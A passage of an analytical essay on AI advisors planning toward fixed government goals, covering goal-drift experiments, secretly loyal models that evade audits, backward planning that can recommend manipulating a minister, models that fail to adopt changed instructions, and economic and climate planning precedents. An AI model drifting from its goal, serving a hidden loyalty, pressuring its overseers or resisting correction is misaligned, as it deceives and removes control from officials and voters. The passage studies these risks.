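An advisor can also stray from the goal it was given, which researchers call goal drift. The early experiments on it are already dated. In one, *Evaluating Goal Drift in Language Model Agents* (Arike, Donoway and colleagues, 2025) had models manage a simulated investment fund, with instructions either to maximise profits or to minimise the carbon emissions of the companies in the fund. The models then received news articles and stakeholder emails that argued for the other goal but never ordered a change. The drift score compared the share of the budget spent on stocks that suited the assigned goal with the share in a run without this pressure, on a scale from 0 for no drift to 1 for the most possible.

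When the instructions simply stated that the goal was profit, the four models scored between 0.51 and 0.93. When the goal was emissions, they scored between 0.25 and 0.37. Adding that the stated goal was the "one and only goal" reduced drift significantly in every case.

Newer models do much better on the same test. *Inherited Goal Drift* (Menon, Saebo and colleagues, 2026) found practically no drift over 30 simulated quarters in any model except the old GPT-4o mini. But when newer models took over a fund that GPT-4o mini had already steered away from its goal, many continued in the wrong direction, and only GPT-5.1 resisted consistently across the investment tests. A government's AI advisor would often take over from an earlier model, because vendors replace models every few months while the files stay. The tests were artificial, though, and *Intent Drift at SME Scale* (2026) notes that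 the original experimenters doubted anyone would deploy an agent with two opposed goals and such explicit pressure.

How far a model drifts from an assigned goal depends partly on its trained preferences. In *Asymmetric Goal Drift in Coding Agents Under Value Conflict*, Saebo, Gibson and colleagues (2026) gave programming agents a rule that favoured one value and planted code comments in favour of another. When GPT-5 mini was told to put efficiency before a security check, it was breaking the rule in every run by the ninth of twelve tasks. It drifted far less when told to put the security check first. A ministry should probably expect more drift if its desired future conflicts with the preferences the vendor trained into the model than if it agrees with them.

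More recent experiments point to a different problem, in which an agent keeps its goal but loses the limits on pursuing it. An agent on a long task builds up more history than it can process at once, so its software periodically replaces the history with a summary. In *The Missing Boundary*, Ying, Wu and colleagues (2026) tested five models on tasks such as sorting mail and releasing software. In a direct comparison, agents took a forbidden action in 87% of runs when the summary left out the limits, and in none when it kept them. In the same way, "unemployment below 4% without making benefits harder to claim" could become "unemployment below 4%" after a few months of summaries. The researchers removed the limits on purpose, so their figures don't show how often ordinary summaries lose them.

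An AI can break a rule that is still in its conversation history. Shen, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *A GHOST in Long-Horizon Agents*, compared tasks that restated a safety rule with matched tasks where the rule appeared only much earlier in the conversation. In 11.5% of the matched cases, GPT-5.5 finished the task safely with the reminder and broke the rule without it. Even a small risk grows with repetition. If the probability of a violation is at least ε on every occasion, the chance of at least one violation in n occasions is at least 1 − (1 − ε)ⁿ. When ε is 1%, that minimum reaches 63% after a hundred occasions. Software that restored the rule and checked each action before it took effect eliminated these failures for GPT-5.5 in the tests. Such software would have much less to check if the AI were an advisor that only writes text, because officials take the actions.

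Officials would also struggle to tell when drift has happened, because a good planner changes its intermediate steps as events unfold. According to *Testing and Evaluation of Agentic AI Systems In Military Command and Control* (2026), current testing has no general criterion for distinguishing drift from acceptable adaptation.

### Hidden loyalties

Drift is accidental, but someone could also deliberately give an advisor a second goal and hide it. *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), a report from Forethought, a research organisation that studies the effects of advanced AI, separates open loyalty from secret loyalty. In its example of open loyalty, a popular president orders AI systems across the executive branch to put presidential directives first, with minimal legal checks. People can see this happening, and in the example officials resign and the press protests. A secretly loyal system appears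 to serve the institution while working for someone else.

Forethought thinks the head of a leading AI company is the person most likely to plant a secret loyalty in an AI system, though a government official, a senior employee or a foreign adversary might also do it. The loyalty could spread if AI systems then build their successors. Most of Forethought's report is about armed robots and seizures of power, and assumes AI far more capable than 2025 systems. The report only briefly mentions that secretly loyal systems could give opponents misleading strategic advice, which an AI advisor could do without any robots.

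Planning backward makes advice that serves a hidden goal hard to detect. Many different steps can plausibly lead to a distant end state, so the advisor can serve the hidden goal just by choosing between options that look equally good. If three companies could build a power line about equally well and the advisor always finds a reason to recommend the same one, each recommendation will pass inspection. An auditor would see the pattern only by comparing many of them.

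In April 2025, Forethought wrote that the deception people could train into AI was basic and easy to discover, and that giving a prominent system a secret loyalty without anyone noticing would be very difficult. The first claim has not held up well. In *Narrow Secret Loyalty Dodges Black-Box Audits*, Lamerton and Roger (2026) gave small models a hidden loyalty to a politician, and tests from the outside mostly missed it. Hiding such a loyalty from the staff of a large AI company may still be hard, but Forethought expects that protection to weaken as AI takes over development work and fewer people see what goes into a model.

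Forethought recommends that auditors examine the training data and code as well as the finished model, and that governments buy critical systems from several independent suppliers. Two vendors are unlikely to have planted the same loyalty in their advisors, so officials can investigate when the advisors disagree. Disagreement is only weak evidence of a planted loyalty, though, because honest models from different vendors also disagree, as Park's results show. Using several suppliers also does little against a leader who controls purchasing, and Forethought concedes that a powerful leader could remove many of the safeguards it recommends.

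### Binding later governments

An end state raises a democratic objection even if a government chose it openly, measured it well and kept to it faithfully. Elections let voters change a government's aims as well as its methods. A government that sets up an advisor in 2026 to plan toward 2045 is choosing an aim for people who will vote in perhaps four later elections, including some not yet born.

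The dispute is older than AI. In 1789 Thomas Jefferson wrote to James Madison that one generation has no right to bind the next, and calculated that laws and public debts should lapse after 19 years. Madison answered that some debts pay for improvements that later generations enjoy, and that laws that keep lapsing leave people unsure of their rights and property.

Climate, pensions and infrastructure all support Madison's view. Much of the carbon dioxide emitted this year will still be in the air in a century. A 25-year-old paying into a pension needs the rules to hold for forty years or more, and a railway tunnel is useless until it is finished. If governments avoid long-term goals, later voters are still constrained, because they inherit a warmer climate or an underfunded pension scheme that they can't repeal. Lovins gave a similar warning about the official energy path.

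This reply shows that governments need goals that last, but not that an AI advisor has to hold them. Britain's Climate Change Act of 2008, passed under a Labour government, required the country to cut its greenhouse gas emissions by 80% from 1990 levels by 2050. In 2019, under a Conservative government, Parliament raised the target to 100%. The goal outlasted several governments, and an elected parliament could still change it. There is a narrower case for giving the goal to an advisor as well, because departments can forget a statute when they approve new gas boilers, and an advisor would bring up the target every time.

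The advisor's calculations also create a danger that a statute alone does not. Suppose a plan has to survive four elections, each with a 20% chance that the winners cancel it. Its chance of surviving all four is 41% (0.8 to the fourth power). Long contracts with heavy cancellation fees might halve the risk at each election, which raises the chance to 66%. That gain comes entirely from making it harder for voters to reverse the plan, with no improvement to the policy, but an advisor that scores plans by their chance of reaching the end state will recommend the contracts.

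All commitments limit later choices to some extent, and people saving for a pension welcome that. But a parliament debating a forty-year contract can treat the loss of freedom as a disadvantage, whereas the AI advisor's score counts it as a benefit unless someone has assigned a value to keeping the choice open. In climate policy, a government has to weigh that value against irreversible damage, so a strong commitment may be justified. Such a commitment is harder to defend for a goal such as improving a country's competitiveness ranking, because later voters would lose little by abandoning it.

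The objection would be much weaker if a new government could tell the advisor to stop. Nobody seems to have tested this with a government advisor, but experiments on withdrawn instructions offer some evidence. In *When Users Change Their Minds*, Zhang, Cao and colleagues (2026) gave eight models tasks in programming, mathematics and other fields. The models got 58–64% fully right when the final task came in a single message, but 18–26% when the same task emerged from a long conversation full of revisions and withdrawals. Length explained little of the loss, since the models did almost as well in an equally long conversation without changes as they did with the single message. One possible reason for the loss is that conclusions drawn from a withdrawn goal stay in the record. Keeping an explicit list of the current requirements recovered only part of the loss.

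Menon and colleagues tested something closer to a change of government. Halfway through a run, they replaced the profit goal in the standing instructions with the emissions goal and left the earlier record in place. Qwen3 and the standard version of Claude Sonnet 4.5 consistently failed to adopt the new goal. A new government that edits its advisor's instructions but keeps four years of the advisor's notes might have the same problem. It could delete the notes, but would then lose the memory that made a continuing advisor useful.

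Menon and colleagues worry that agents that resist drift may also resist correction. In their tests, though, the GPT-5 models mostly kept their goal when sent persuasive emails and still switched at once when their standing instructions changed. An advisor can therefore resist lobbyists and still obey a new minister. This depends on who can edit the standing instructions, because the advisor receives both an election result and a lobbyist's request as text.

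## How a path is computed backward, and where the computation misleads

An advisor with a goal in its standing instructions still has to work out what a minister can do this year to advance it. It can search backward from the goal through the actions that might bring it about, or it can assume that the government has reached the goal and infer what the government probably did beforehand. Both methods can produce a plan that reads well but is wrong for reasons that are hard to see in the plan itself.

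### Searching backward from a target

*Regression Planning*, part of an AI textbook by David Poole and Alan Mackworth, describes the standard method. The program starts with a list of possible actions. For each action, the list gives the preconditions, which must hold before anyone can take it, and the effects, which hold afterwards. The search then runs as follows:

1. Write down the conditions that make up the goal.
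2. If all of them are true today, stop.
3. Otherwise, choose an action that would bring about at least one of the conditions without undoing any of the others.
4. Cross out the conditions that this action brings about, add its preconditions, and go back to step 2.

In symbols, if g is the current set of conditions and a is the chosen action, the new set is pre(a) ∪ (g \ eff(a)). The search finds the last action first, so the program reverses the list at the end.

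Step 3 also determines the order of the actions. In one of the textbook's examples, a robot has to bring Sam a coffee and finish with a coffee in its own hand. Delivering can't be the last action, because it leaves the robot without a coffee, so the robot must deliver one cup and then fetch another.

For the labour ministry's target of unemployment below 4% by 2030, suppose the list of actions includes a wage subsidy, which pays employers part of the wages of unemployed people they hire.

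| Conditions still missing | Last action before they hold | What that action requires |
|---|---|---|
| Unemployment is below 4% | Employers hire with the subsidy | The subsidy is law |
| The subsidy is law | Parliament passes the bill | The minister agrees to propose it, and the public accepts the cost |
| The minister agrees, and the public accepts the cost | The ministry runs a publicity campaign | The ministry has cost estimates |
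| The minister agrees | The advisor submits a report that persuades the minister | The ministry has cost estimates |

The ministry already has cost estimates, so the search stops. Reading the actions from the bottom up gives the plan: persuade the minister, win over the public, pass the bill, and wait for employers to hire.

This table lists "the minister agrees" and "the subsidy is law" in the same way, as conditions that are false today and that some action can make true. But the minister is supposed to decide whether there will be a subsidy at all. If the minister refuses, the condition is still unmet, and the search moves on to another action that might produce agreement, such as a second report with more alarming figures. Nothing in the four steps requires that report to be honest. The search continues this way even if training has given the advisor no incentive to influence the minister,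 because the minister's consent is written down as a condition to be met.

The designers of a program with a fixed list of actions can fix this simply by removing every action whose effect is a decision by the minister or a change in public opinion. The program can then no longer plan to obtain the minister's agreement, and has to return one plan for each answer the minister might give. A language model is harder to restrict because it has no fixed list and can generate new actions as it writes. It is also unclear how much to remove, because ministries run publicity campaigns for good reasons and a sensible policy can fail if nobody explains it.

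Searching backward saves work when few actions lead directly to the goal. If a planner has ten options at each of six steps, there are a million possible sequences. If only two actions could come immediately before each condition, working backward leaves 64 sequences. *Discrete Diffusion Models Exploit Asymmetry to Solve Lookahead Planning Tasks* (2026) describes a similar pattern in puzzles where the way forward branches repeatedly but the way back is often fixed. Heating all homes without gas by 2045 is a little like this, because the lifetime of a boiler determines when sales must stop. Unemployment below 4% is different, because many combinations of policy and luck could lead to it.

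Backward search also identifies which facts to monitor while a plan is carried out. *Satisficing and Optimal Generalised Planning via Goal Regression* (2025) explains that the procedure finds the smallest set of facts on which the rest of a plan depends, and that researchers have used it to monitor plans in progress. This would suit an advisor with a standing goal, which could check whether a fall in gas prices affects any of those facts and leave the plan alone if it doesn't.

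The textbook warns that some of the new conditions may be impossible to achieve, and that this is often hard to tell from the action descriptions. A budget plan might require higher pensions, lower taxes and less borrowing. There is an action for each, but a government can't achieve all three unless it cuts other spending or the economy grows. A program without a rule connecting the three may keep searching for a long time.

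Separate plans for parts of a goal can also conflict. Pollock says in *The Logical Foundations of Goal-Regression Planning in Autonomous Agents* that AI researchers have only partly solved this problem. If a government plans home insulation and new housing separately, each plan may work alone while both count on the same 20,000 builders. A person might notice this, but a program will detect it only if the descriptions of the actions include builders.

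### Assuming success

The search above treats the effects of an action as certain, but the effects of policies never are. A method that allows for chance starts with a statistical model of how events unfold. It then assumes success and calculates which actions would probably have preceded it, much as a doctor reasons from a symptom to its likely cause. By Bayes' rule, the probability of an action given success is proportional to the probability of success given the action, multiplied by how common the action was to begin with.

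Levine (2018), in *Reinforcement Learning and Control as Probabilistic Inference*, sets out the mathematics. In a simplified version, each outcome has a value v, which is 0 for the best outcome and negative for all others. An outcome counts as a success with probability exp(v). An outcome worth 0 therefore always counts as a success, one worth −2 counts 13.5% of the time, and one worth −10 counts about once in 22,000 times. The score of an action is the logarithm of its average chance of success:

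score = log(average of exp(v))

Suppose a government has two options. Option A is certain to have a value of −2, while Option B has an equal chance of 0 or −10.

| Option | Possible values | Average value | Score when assuming success |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | −2 for certain | −2 | −2 |
| B | 0 or −10, equally likely | −5 | −0.69 |

For B, the average of exp(v) is half of 1 plus half of 0.00005, or about 0.5, and the logarithm of 0.5 is −0.69. B therefore scores higher than A, although its average value is much lower. The bad outcome barely affects the score. If it were −1,000 instead of −10, B's average value would be −500, but its score would still be −0.69. B would score higher than A even with only a 14% chance of the good outcome.

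The calculation goes wrong because assuming success makes good luck look more likely than it is. If someone chose B and the result counted as a success, the probability that the gamble paid off is 99.995%. The calculation therefore treats the good outcome as nearly guaranteed. Levine describes this as assuming that the planner has some control over chance events as well as over its own actions.

His correction keeps the probabilities of chance events at their true values, so that assuming success can change only the choice of action. Each option's score is then its average value, which is −2 for A and −5 for the other option. The corrected planner still picks its actions partly at random, with probability proportional to exp(score), so in this example it chooses A 95% of the time.

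How much risk the uncorrected planner takes depends on the units used for the values. Dividing every value by ten gives A a score of −0.2 and B a score of −0.38, so the planner chooses A even without the correction. For small risks, the score is roughly the average value plus half the variance, so uncertainty raises it. Whoever chose the scale of the values therefore also set how much risk the government accepts, probably without meaning to.

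*You Can't Count on Luck* (Paster, McIlraith and Ba, 2022) shows that the same mistake affects systems that learn from records of past decisions. The paper examines Decision Transformer, a system that takes the result a user wants and produces an action that usually preceded it in the records. In the simplest test, one action always scored 1 and the other two were gambles, one of which averaged −2.5 but sometimes scored 1. The records contained the three actions equally often. Of the records that ended with a score of 1, two-thirds came from the safe action and one-third from this losing gamble. A system that copies those records when asked for a score of 1 therefore takes the gamble a third of the time and averages −0.17. Collecting more data doesn't help, because the new records contain lucky gambles in the same proportion.

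Paster and colleagues corrected this by sorting past cases into groups so that a case's group gave no information about luck. In the gambling test, a group might hold all the cases with the same action. They labelled each case with its group's average payoff and trained the system on those labels, so that it looked for actions that pay well on average. The corrected system earned the full 1.0 in the gambling test, where Decision Transformer earned −0.02. In Connect Four, against an unpredictable opponent, it scored 0.99, while Decision Transformer scored 0.80.

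A language model that writes an account of how a country succeeded by 2045, or a group of officials in a backcasting workshop who ask what needed to happen, can easily make the same mistake without calculating Levine's score. If they ask what countries with a world-class chip industry did first, large subsidies will be high on the list, but the countries that paid subsidies and got no industry won't be in the sample. Officials can guard against this by asking how many of the governments that took a given step reached the goal, and what happened to the others.

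Levine's correction doesn't help if the goal is a threshold. Suppose one plan would bring unemployment to 4.5% for certain, and another would bring it to 3.9% or 9% with equal chance. Only the gamble can meet a target of below 4%, so a planner that maximises the chance of meeting the target will choose it, even though unemployment would average 6.45%. The planner makes this choice even when its probabilities are correct. To avoid the gamble, the ministry would have to score plans by the unemployment they lead to, or at least specify how much worse 9% is than 4.5%.

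### Language models and the backward direction

A language model can plan backward in ordinary words, without a list of actions or a table of values. In 2024 models did this badly. In *Thinking Forward and Backward*, Ren, Ichter and Majumdar (2024) gave OpenAI's GPT-4o three kinds of puzzle: finding the shortest route through a network, turning one list of numbers into another, and restacking four coloured blocks. The model had up to six attempts at a plan, working either from the start to the goal or from the goal to the start, and checked its own plans. In a network of 12 points with one-way links, it found the shortest route 62.5% of the time when it worked forward and 29% when it worked backward. With the blocks, it succeeded 39.5% of the time working forward and 20.5% working backward.

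On the network puzzles, the model generally did better in a given direction when an ordinary search program had less work to do in that direction. Apart from this effect, the model did worse when working backward. Ren and colleagues suspected that this was because language models write from left to right, and perhaps also because of the text they learn from. To avoid the problem, they swapped the start and the goal, had the model plan forward through the swapped puzzle, and then reversed the answer. When the model could try both the original and the swapped version, its success rate rose to 80% on the 12-point network and 48.5% on the blocks. This method works well for puzzles in which every move has an opposite, but a step such as a publicity campaign has no obvious opposite.

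GPT-4o is out of date, and nobody seems to have repeated the comparison on current models, which are much better at planning in general. In *Frontier Large Language Models Rival State-of-the-Art Planners*, Corrêa, Pereira and Seipp (2025) wrote 360 new planning tasks and checked every answer with a program. Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro solved 245 of them, the best conventional planning program solved 234, and the old GPT-3.5 solved none. Some of the block puzzles had 477 blocks. *End-to-end PDDL Planning with Hardcoded and Dynamic Agents* (2025) reports an average success rate of 97% for the smaller Gemini 3 Flash on other tasks from the collection that supplied Ren's block puzzles.

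These results don't show whether the models planned forward or backward, and any valid plan counted as a success, however wasteful. Corrêa and colleagues found that in the block puzzles the model often took every stack apart and rebuilt from the table. That solves the puzzle, but a government can't dismantle its health service to rearrange it.

Models still showed some weakness in working backward in 2026, at least in narrower tests. *The Position Curse* (2026) found that models which reliably pick out an item counted from the start of a list become unreliable when they have to count from the end. That tests lookup rather than planning. Liu, Li and colleagues (2026) came closer to testing planning in *Constructing Reverse Thinking*. They collected 171 mathematics problems that are easier to solve backward, and GPT-5 still failed some of them. The larger models made no obvious arithmetic mistakes,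 but they overlooked possible cases, ignored constraints, and relied on unchecked assumptions. An official would find errors like these much harder to spot in a policy paper than a wrong sum.

Developers can work around much of this. In the method from *Reason from Future* (2025), the model alternates between working out what the situation must be just before the goal and taking a step forward toward that situation. *Edit-As-Act* (2026), a system for rearranging the contents of 3D rooms, has a language model propose steps backward from the goal. A conventional program rejects any step that is geometrically impossible or undoes earlier progress, and the model gets three tries at each step. Where checks like these are possible, the direction of planning is probably a minor problem by now. A program can check steps against a room's geometry, but no program can check for a labour ministry whether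 employers will really hire because of a subsidy.

### Whether models know what a policy would cause

In their tasks, Corrêa and colleagues gave the model a file that specified exactly what each action required and what it changed. For example, driving a truck from Paris to London puts the truck in London. An advisor to a ministry has to supply this information from its own knowledge, and its plan depends on getting it right.

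*Thinking Fast, Thinking Wrong* (He, 2026) tested this knowledge with 40 findings from published research on the effects of past policies. Some were counter-intuitive. For example, when daycare centres began fining parents who collected their children late, more parents came late, apparently because the fine felt like a price. Four models answered each question ten times under each of five prompt styles, giving 8,000 answers. They got 98.7% of the yes-or-no questions right, but 69.3% of those that asked whether a policy had increased something, decreased it or made no significant difference.

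The main conclusion of He's study is that step-by-step reasoning helps less when the true answer is surprising. On the three-way questions, asking the models to reason this way raised accuracy by 26.7 percentage points for obvious findings and by 13.8 points for counter-intuitive ones. Over all the prompts, though, the models were about equally accurate on both kinds, getting 68.2% of the obvious cases right and 69% of the counter-intuitive ones. The differences between models were much larger. On the counter-intuitive three-way questions, GPT-5.2 was right 94.5% of the time and the older GPT-4.1 only 43.2%, when guessing would give 33%. The comparison rests on only eight counter-intuitive cases, and the people who checked He's sorting of the findings into obvious and surprising often disagreed.

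The most worrying result for governments came from a prompt that described an invented consensus among analysts that the policy had no effect. Accuracy on the three-way questions fell from 72% with a plain question to 34%, about the level of guessing. Government briefings often include claims about what analysts agree on, and some of those claims are wrong.

Even the good scores don't establish that a model can predict the effect of a new policy. He deliberately chose well-known findings that had probably appeared in the models' training data, so a model could have answered partly from memory. The questions also asked only for the direction of an effect, but a labour ministry needs to know whether a subsidy would lower unemployment by 0.1 percentage points or by 2. A backward plan also depends on many such judgments. If an advisor gets each one right 94% of the time, and its errors are independent,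 it will get every step of an eight-step plan right 61% of the time. At 69% accuracy per step, the figure is 5%.

A second test measured how well a model could predict individual people's behavior under a policy. China has hundreds of millions of flexible workers, who have no regular employer and can choose whether to join a public pension scheme. One scheme is cheap and pays little, and the other pays more but requires them to cover the whole contribution themselves. In *Can Large Language Models Anticipate Behavioral Responses to Social Policies?*, Li, Liu and colleagues (2026) trained a model on 2019 survey data to predict who joined and which scheme they chose. On 2,350 workers it hadn't seen, it scored 0.93 on a measure where 1 means no errors. Claude Opus 4.6 did about equally well without this training. On samples from four other surveys, the trained model averaged 0.75.

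These are good predictions, but they don't answer the question in the title. The model received each worker's contribution history, and many people who paid into a scheme last year will pay again this year. In one difficult case, it correctly predicted that a worker with a very low income was in the resident scheme, partly because that person had contributed for 14 years without a break. The test shows that the model can predict who is enrolled under the existing rules, but a backward planner also has to predict what happens when the rules change. If the government doubled the minimum contribution, for example, the worker's 14 years would be a much weaker guide. Li and colleagues leave systematic tests of changed policies to future work.

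Models forecast much better than this might suggest. Metaculus, a forecasting platform, compares a team of ten professional forecasters with a team of the ten best bots. In *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results*, Ben Wilson (2026) reports that the professionals led by 0.26 points per question, down from 20 in the second quarter of 2025 and far too small a gap to distinguish from chance. Four of the ten professionals still did better than every individual bot. According to *Tetlock Among the Machines* (de Neufville, 2026), the Forecasting Research Institute announced in July that AI agents had probably caught up with skilled forecasters on its own benchmark.

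These results are not evidence that models can plan. A forecaster can use anything that tends to go with the outcome, whether or not it causes it. For example, governments tend to introduce wage subsidies in a slump, so a good forecaster who hears that a country is about to introduce one might correctly predict higher unemployment. A planner who mistook that forecast for the effect of the subsidy would reject a policy that works. Forecasters can also learn from their scores, but a planner's estimate of the subsidy's effect can't be scored in the same way, because nobody observes what unemployment would have been without it.

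### When people anticipate the plan

Economists tried to compute policy backward from its targets long before language models existed. Jan Tinbergen, who directed the Dutch government's Central Planning Bureau, set out the method in *On the Theory of Economic Policy* (1952). Economists normally use an economic model to calculate the results of given government decisions. Tinbergen fixed the results and solved the same equations for the decisions.

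Suppose a model of the economy contains two relationships. Each extra billion of public spending lowers unemployment by 0.2 percentage points and adds a billion to the deficit. Each extra billion of tax raises unemployment by 0.1 points and takes a billion off the deficit. The government wants unemployment to fall by one point and the deficit to stay where it is. If s is extra spending and t is extra tax, both in billions, then:

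−0.2s + 0.1t = −1

s − t = 0

The solution is 10 billion of each. The government could reach the unemployment target with 5 billion of spending alone, but the deficit would grow by the same amount. Tinbergen's general rule is that a government needs at least as many independent instruments as it has fixed targets.

The method works if the numbers 0.2 and 0.1 stay the same when the government acts on them. Robert Lucas argued in *Econometric Policy Evaluation* (1976) that they often won't. Such numbers summarise how people behaved in the past, which depended on what they expected the government to do. If the government adopts a new policy rule, people's expectations change, and so does their behaviour. One of Lucas's examples was a tax credit for business investment. Past data may show that firms invest more when they get the credit, but if firms learn that governments now grant credits whenever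 investment is weak, they have a reason to delay investing until the next credit.

This objection applies to language models too, because they learn what policies do from accounts of past policies. A model might do better than a fixed set of equations, since its training text also covers anticipation and it can reason about how a firm would respond to news of a policy. Neither He's questions nor the pension study tests whether it does so reliably. The objection matters less when a change is small and people don't pay attention to it, because the old numbers will probably still be accurate.

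Finn Kydland and Edward Prescott went further in *Rules Rather than Discretion* (1977), showing that even a well-meaning government with a correct model can do badly if it chooses the best action afresh each time. One of their examples is a flood plain. Suppose 100 families are thinking of building there. Each would gain 20,000 euros from the location if the government protects the houses with a levee, and would lose 100,000 euros in a flood if it doesn't. The levee costs 5 million euros. The government would prefer that nobody build there, so it announces that there will be no levee.

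But once the houses are there, the government must choose between 10 million in damage and a 5 million levee, so it builds the levee. The families can predict this, so they ignore the announcement and build. They gain 2 million between them and the levee costs 5 million, so the country is 3 million worse off than if the plain had stayed empty. The government made no mistake at any point, given the situation it was in.

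An advisor that replans whenever circumstances change would do what this government does, advising against building on the plain and then recommending the levee once the houses were up. Better models would make both pieces of advice more accurate but wouldn't remove the loss. They might make the problem worse, because developers and their lawyers could give the same facts to a similar commercial model and see what advice the government is likely to get.

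The reply is that governments should choose rules and announce them. If the law prohibits levees on the plain and people believe the law will last, the families build elsewhere and nobody loses anything. Announcing a rule early can also give people time to prepare. When a government announces that sales of gas boilers will end in 2030, manufacturers can change their production and installers can train before the ban takes effect. Some households will also hurry to buy a boiler in 2029, so the planner has to account for both kinds of reaction. A planner working backward can do this by comparing rules, and the behaviour each rule would produce, instead of choosing one action at a time.

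A rule works only if people expect the government to keep it, and an AI advisor can't provide that assurance because ministers are free to ignore its advice. But it could point out that building the levee would break the rule and make the next announcement less believable. That is a reason to give an advisor a standing goal, if the goal includes keeping announced rules. However, a lasting rule also binds later voters. Kydland and Prescott suggested letting legislatures change the rules, but having the changes take effect only after two years. Voters could then still get rid of a rule, but nobody could build on a flood plain hoping the government would drop the rule the following week.

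## What climate models, budget models and crisis simulations show

No government has published results from an AI advisor with a standing goal. The closest record is in climate research, where modellers have spent about two decades computing ways to reach fixed targets and governments have read the results.

### The cheapest route to a temperature limit

An integrated assessment model links a simplified economy and energy system to a simplified climate. Modellers enter assumptions about population, growth and the cost of each technology, then set a limit, such as 2°C of warming. The program looks for the cheapest combination of power stations, fuels and land use that stays within the limit.

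In one common type of model, the program chooses the investments for every year of the century at once. It minimises

total cost = Σ cost(t) / (1 + r)^t

on the condition that total emissions stay within a carbon budget, the amount of carbon dioxide the world can still emit before it passes the limit. Here t is the number of years from now, and r is the discount rate, which makes later costs count for less. Other models move forward a few years at a time under a carbon price, and the modellers raise the price until the result meets the limit. Neither type reasons backward step by step, as the planner in the coffee example did, but in both the modellers fix the end first and the program calculates the path.

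Many of the cheapest paths rely on removing carbon dioxide from the air later in the century. The main method in the models is bioenergy with carbon capture and storage (BECCS). Farmers grow crops, which absorb carbon dioxide, and power stations burn the crops, capture the gas and pump it underground.

Removal counts as negative emissions, so it increases the amount the world can emit. If the budget is 500 billion tonnes and the world emits 40 billion a year, the budget lasts twelve and a half years. If the program allows 300 billion tonnes to be removed later, the world can emit 800 billion first, which takes twenty years at the same rate. The temperature may go over the limit in the meantime and come back down, which modellers call overshoot.

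Discounting makes the later removal look cheap. At a discount rate of 5%, removing a tonne for $200 in 55 years counts as about $14 today, so the program selects that over cutting a tonne now for $50. At 2%, the same removal counts as $67, and it selects the cut now. The prices are made up, but they show how much of the plan can depend on the discount rate, which most readers of the plan never see. The basic sum also treats the removal as certain, although the technology could fail at that scale, or a government in 2080 could decide not to pay for it, which is the kind of broken promise Kydland and Prescott described.

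Leaving out failed runs also distorts cost estimates. When a limit is very strict, some models find no way to meet it and so produce no cost estimate. Tavoni and Tol (2010), in *Counting only the hits?*, pointed out that the average then covers only the models that met the limit, which makes the cost look too low. Models that allowed large-scale carbon removal were more likely to meet it. Officials make the same mistake when they study only the countries that succeeded in building a chip industry.

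### How carbon removal got into the official pathways

The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC) assesses climate research for the world's governments. *The politics of anticipation* (Beck and Mahony, 2018) traces how plans that depended on bioenergy with carbon capture and storage (BECCS) became part of the IPCC's standard set of plans. In 1990 the IPCC resolved that its work would be relevant to policy but never prescribe it. Before 2007, its scenarios described how societies might develop without climate policy, and climate modellers calculated the resulting warming.

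Researchers then reversed the order, first fixing how much extra heat the atmosphere would trap in 2100, measured in watts per square metre, and then asking what kind of economy would lead there. At a meeting in September 2007, they disagreed about whether the lowest end point should be 2.9 or 2.6 watts. Only one group had produced a 2.6 pathway, and even its creators doubted it was technically feasible. Malte Meinshausen, Bill Hare and others at the meeting answered that leaving it out would itself prescribe policy, because scientists and governments would never examine that future.

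A committee reviewed the pathway's assumptions, logic and calculations, and four modelling teams produced their own versions. All four reached 2.6 watts per square metre, and all relied heavily on BECCS at a scale nobody had tried. The committee acknowledged that the assumptions would be very challenging to meet, but it recommended the pathway because it was logically sound and other teams could reproduce it.

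Using four independent teams protects well against programming errors but much less well against an assumption that all four share. The committee's checks established that the plan followed from its assumptions, but provided little evidence about whether farmers would give up the land or voters would accept the pipelines. An AI advisor's plan could pass the same kind of review because its reviewers share its assumptions, especially if they are other language models that learned from the same literature.

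### Whether the pathways shaped policy

Beck and Mahony argue in *The IPCC and the politics of anticipation* (2017) that projections of the future climate may come to function as a kind of regulatory science, meaning research on which officials base their rules. In a later paper, they go further and attribute a "world-making" power to pathways, the modelled routes to a climate target. Once an authoritative body publishes a pathway that uses a technology, governments can plan around that technology even if it exists mostly in models. They can then adopt a target that would otherwise look out of reach, and may feel less pressure to cut emissions immediately.

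It seems very likely that the pathways made strict limits look attainable, but it is much harder to establish that they delayed emission cuts. Markusson, McLaren and Tyfield (2018), in *Towards a cultural political economy of mitigation deterrence by negative emissions technologies*, share the worry but concede that it is difficult to determine whether the prospect of removal is holding back action. Governments were slow to cut emissions long before anyone modelled BECCS, and nobody can observe what would have happened if the IPCC had left out the 2.6 pathway. The pathways also partly reflected political demand. Beck and Mahony report that policymakers, particularly in the European Union, had been asking modellers for a low pathway.

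Modellers reply that their work maps the options and leaves the choice to others. In *Mapmakers and navigators, facts and values* (2014), Ottmar Edenhofer, who had co-chaired the IPCC's group on mitigation, and Jan Minx describe scientists as mapmakers and politicians as navigators. A pathway describes what would have to be true for the world to meet a limit, and it is a mistake to read it as a promise. Beck and Oomen (2021), in *Imagining the corridor of climate mitigation*, call the mapmaker role self-proclaimed and examine how the IPCC performs it.

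The reply is right about what a single pathway means but less convincing about the full set of pathways. Around the time of the Paris Agreement of 2015, most of the pathways that kept warming below 2°C used large-scale carbon removal, so a minister who consulted them saw few alternatives. The best solution was to produce more alternatives, and modellers did. Grubler and colleagues (2018) published a route to 1.5°C that relies on much lower energy demand and uses no BECCS. Rogelj and colleagues (2019) proposed setting a limit on peak warming, so that a model could no longer meet a target for 2100 by overshooting it and bringing temperatures back down later.

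These changes widened the range. In the IPCC's 2022 report on mitigation, the pathways that limit warming to 1.5°C with little or no overshoot use BECCS to remove between 30 and 780 billion tonnes of carbon dioxide by 2100. The same report concludes that reaching net zero will require some removal, because emissions from sources such as farming and aviation are hard to eliminate. *The State of Carbon Dioxide Removal* (2024) puts actual removal by the newer methods, including BECCS, at only about 1.3 million tonnes a year. Forests accounted for nearly all other removal.

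The debate is now mostly about how much carbon removal to count on and how to stop it from replacing emissions cuts. McLaren and colleagues (2019) suggested separate targets for the two, so that a government that falls behind on cuts can't make up the difference with removal it expects in 2070. Separate targets would also suit an advisor with a standing goal. If a ministry sets one target for homes already converted from gas and another for homes that depend on unproven technology, the advisor can't quietly substitute the second for the first.

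### A budget model for development targets

Climate models mostly leave out the officials who carry out a plan. *Policy Priority Inference* (2020), by Omar Guerrero of the Alan Turing Institute and Gonzalo Castañeda, an economist in Mexico City, models these officials. Its method relates government spending to many development targets, such as the United Nations' Sustainable Development Goals for 2030.

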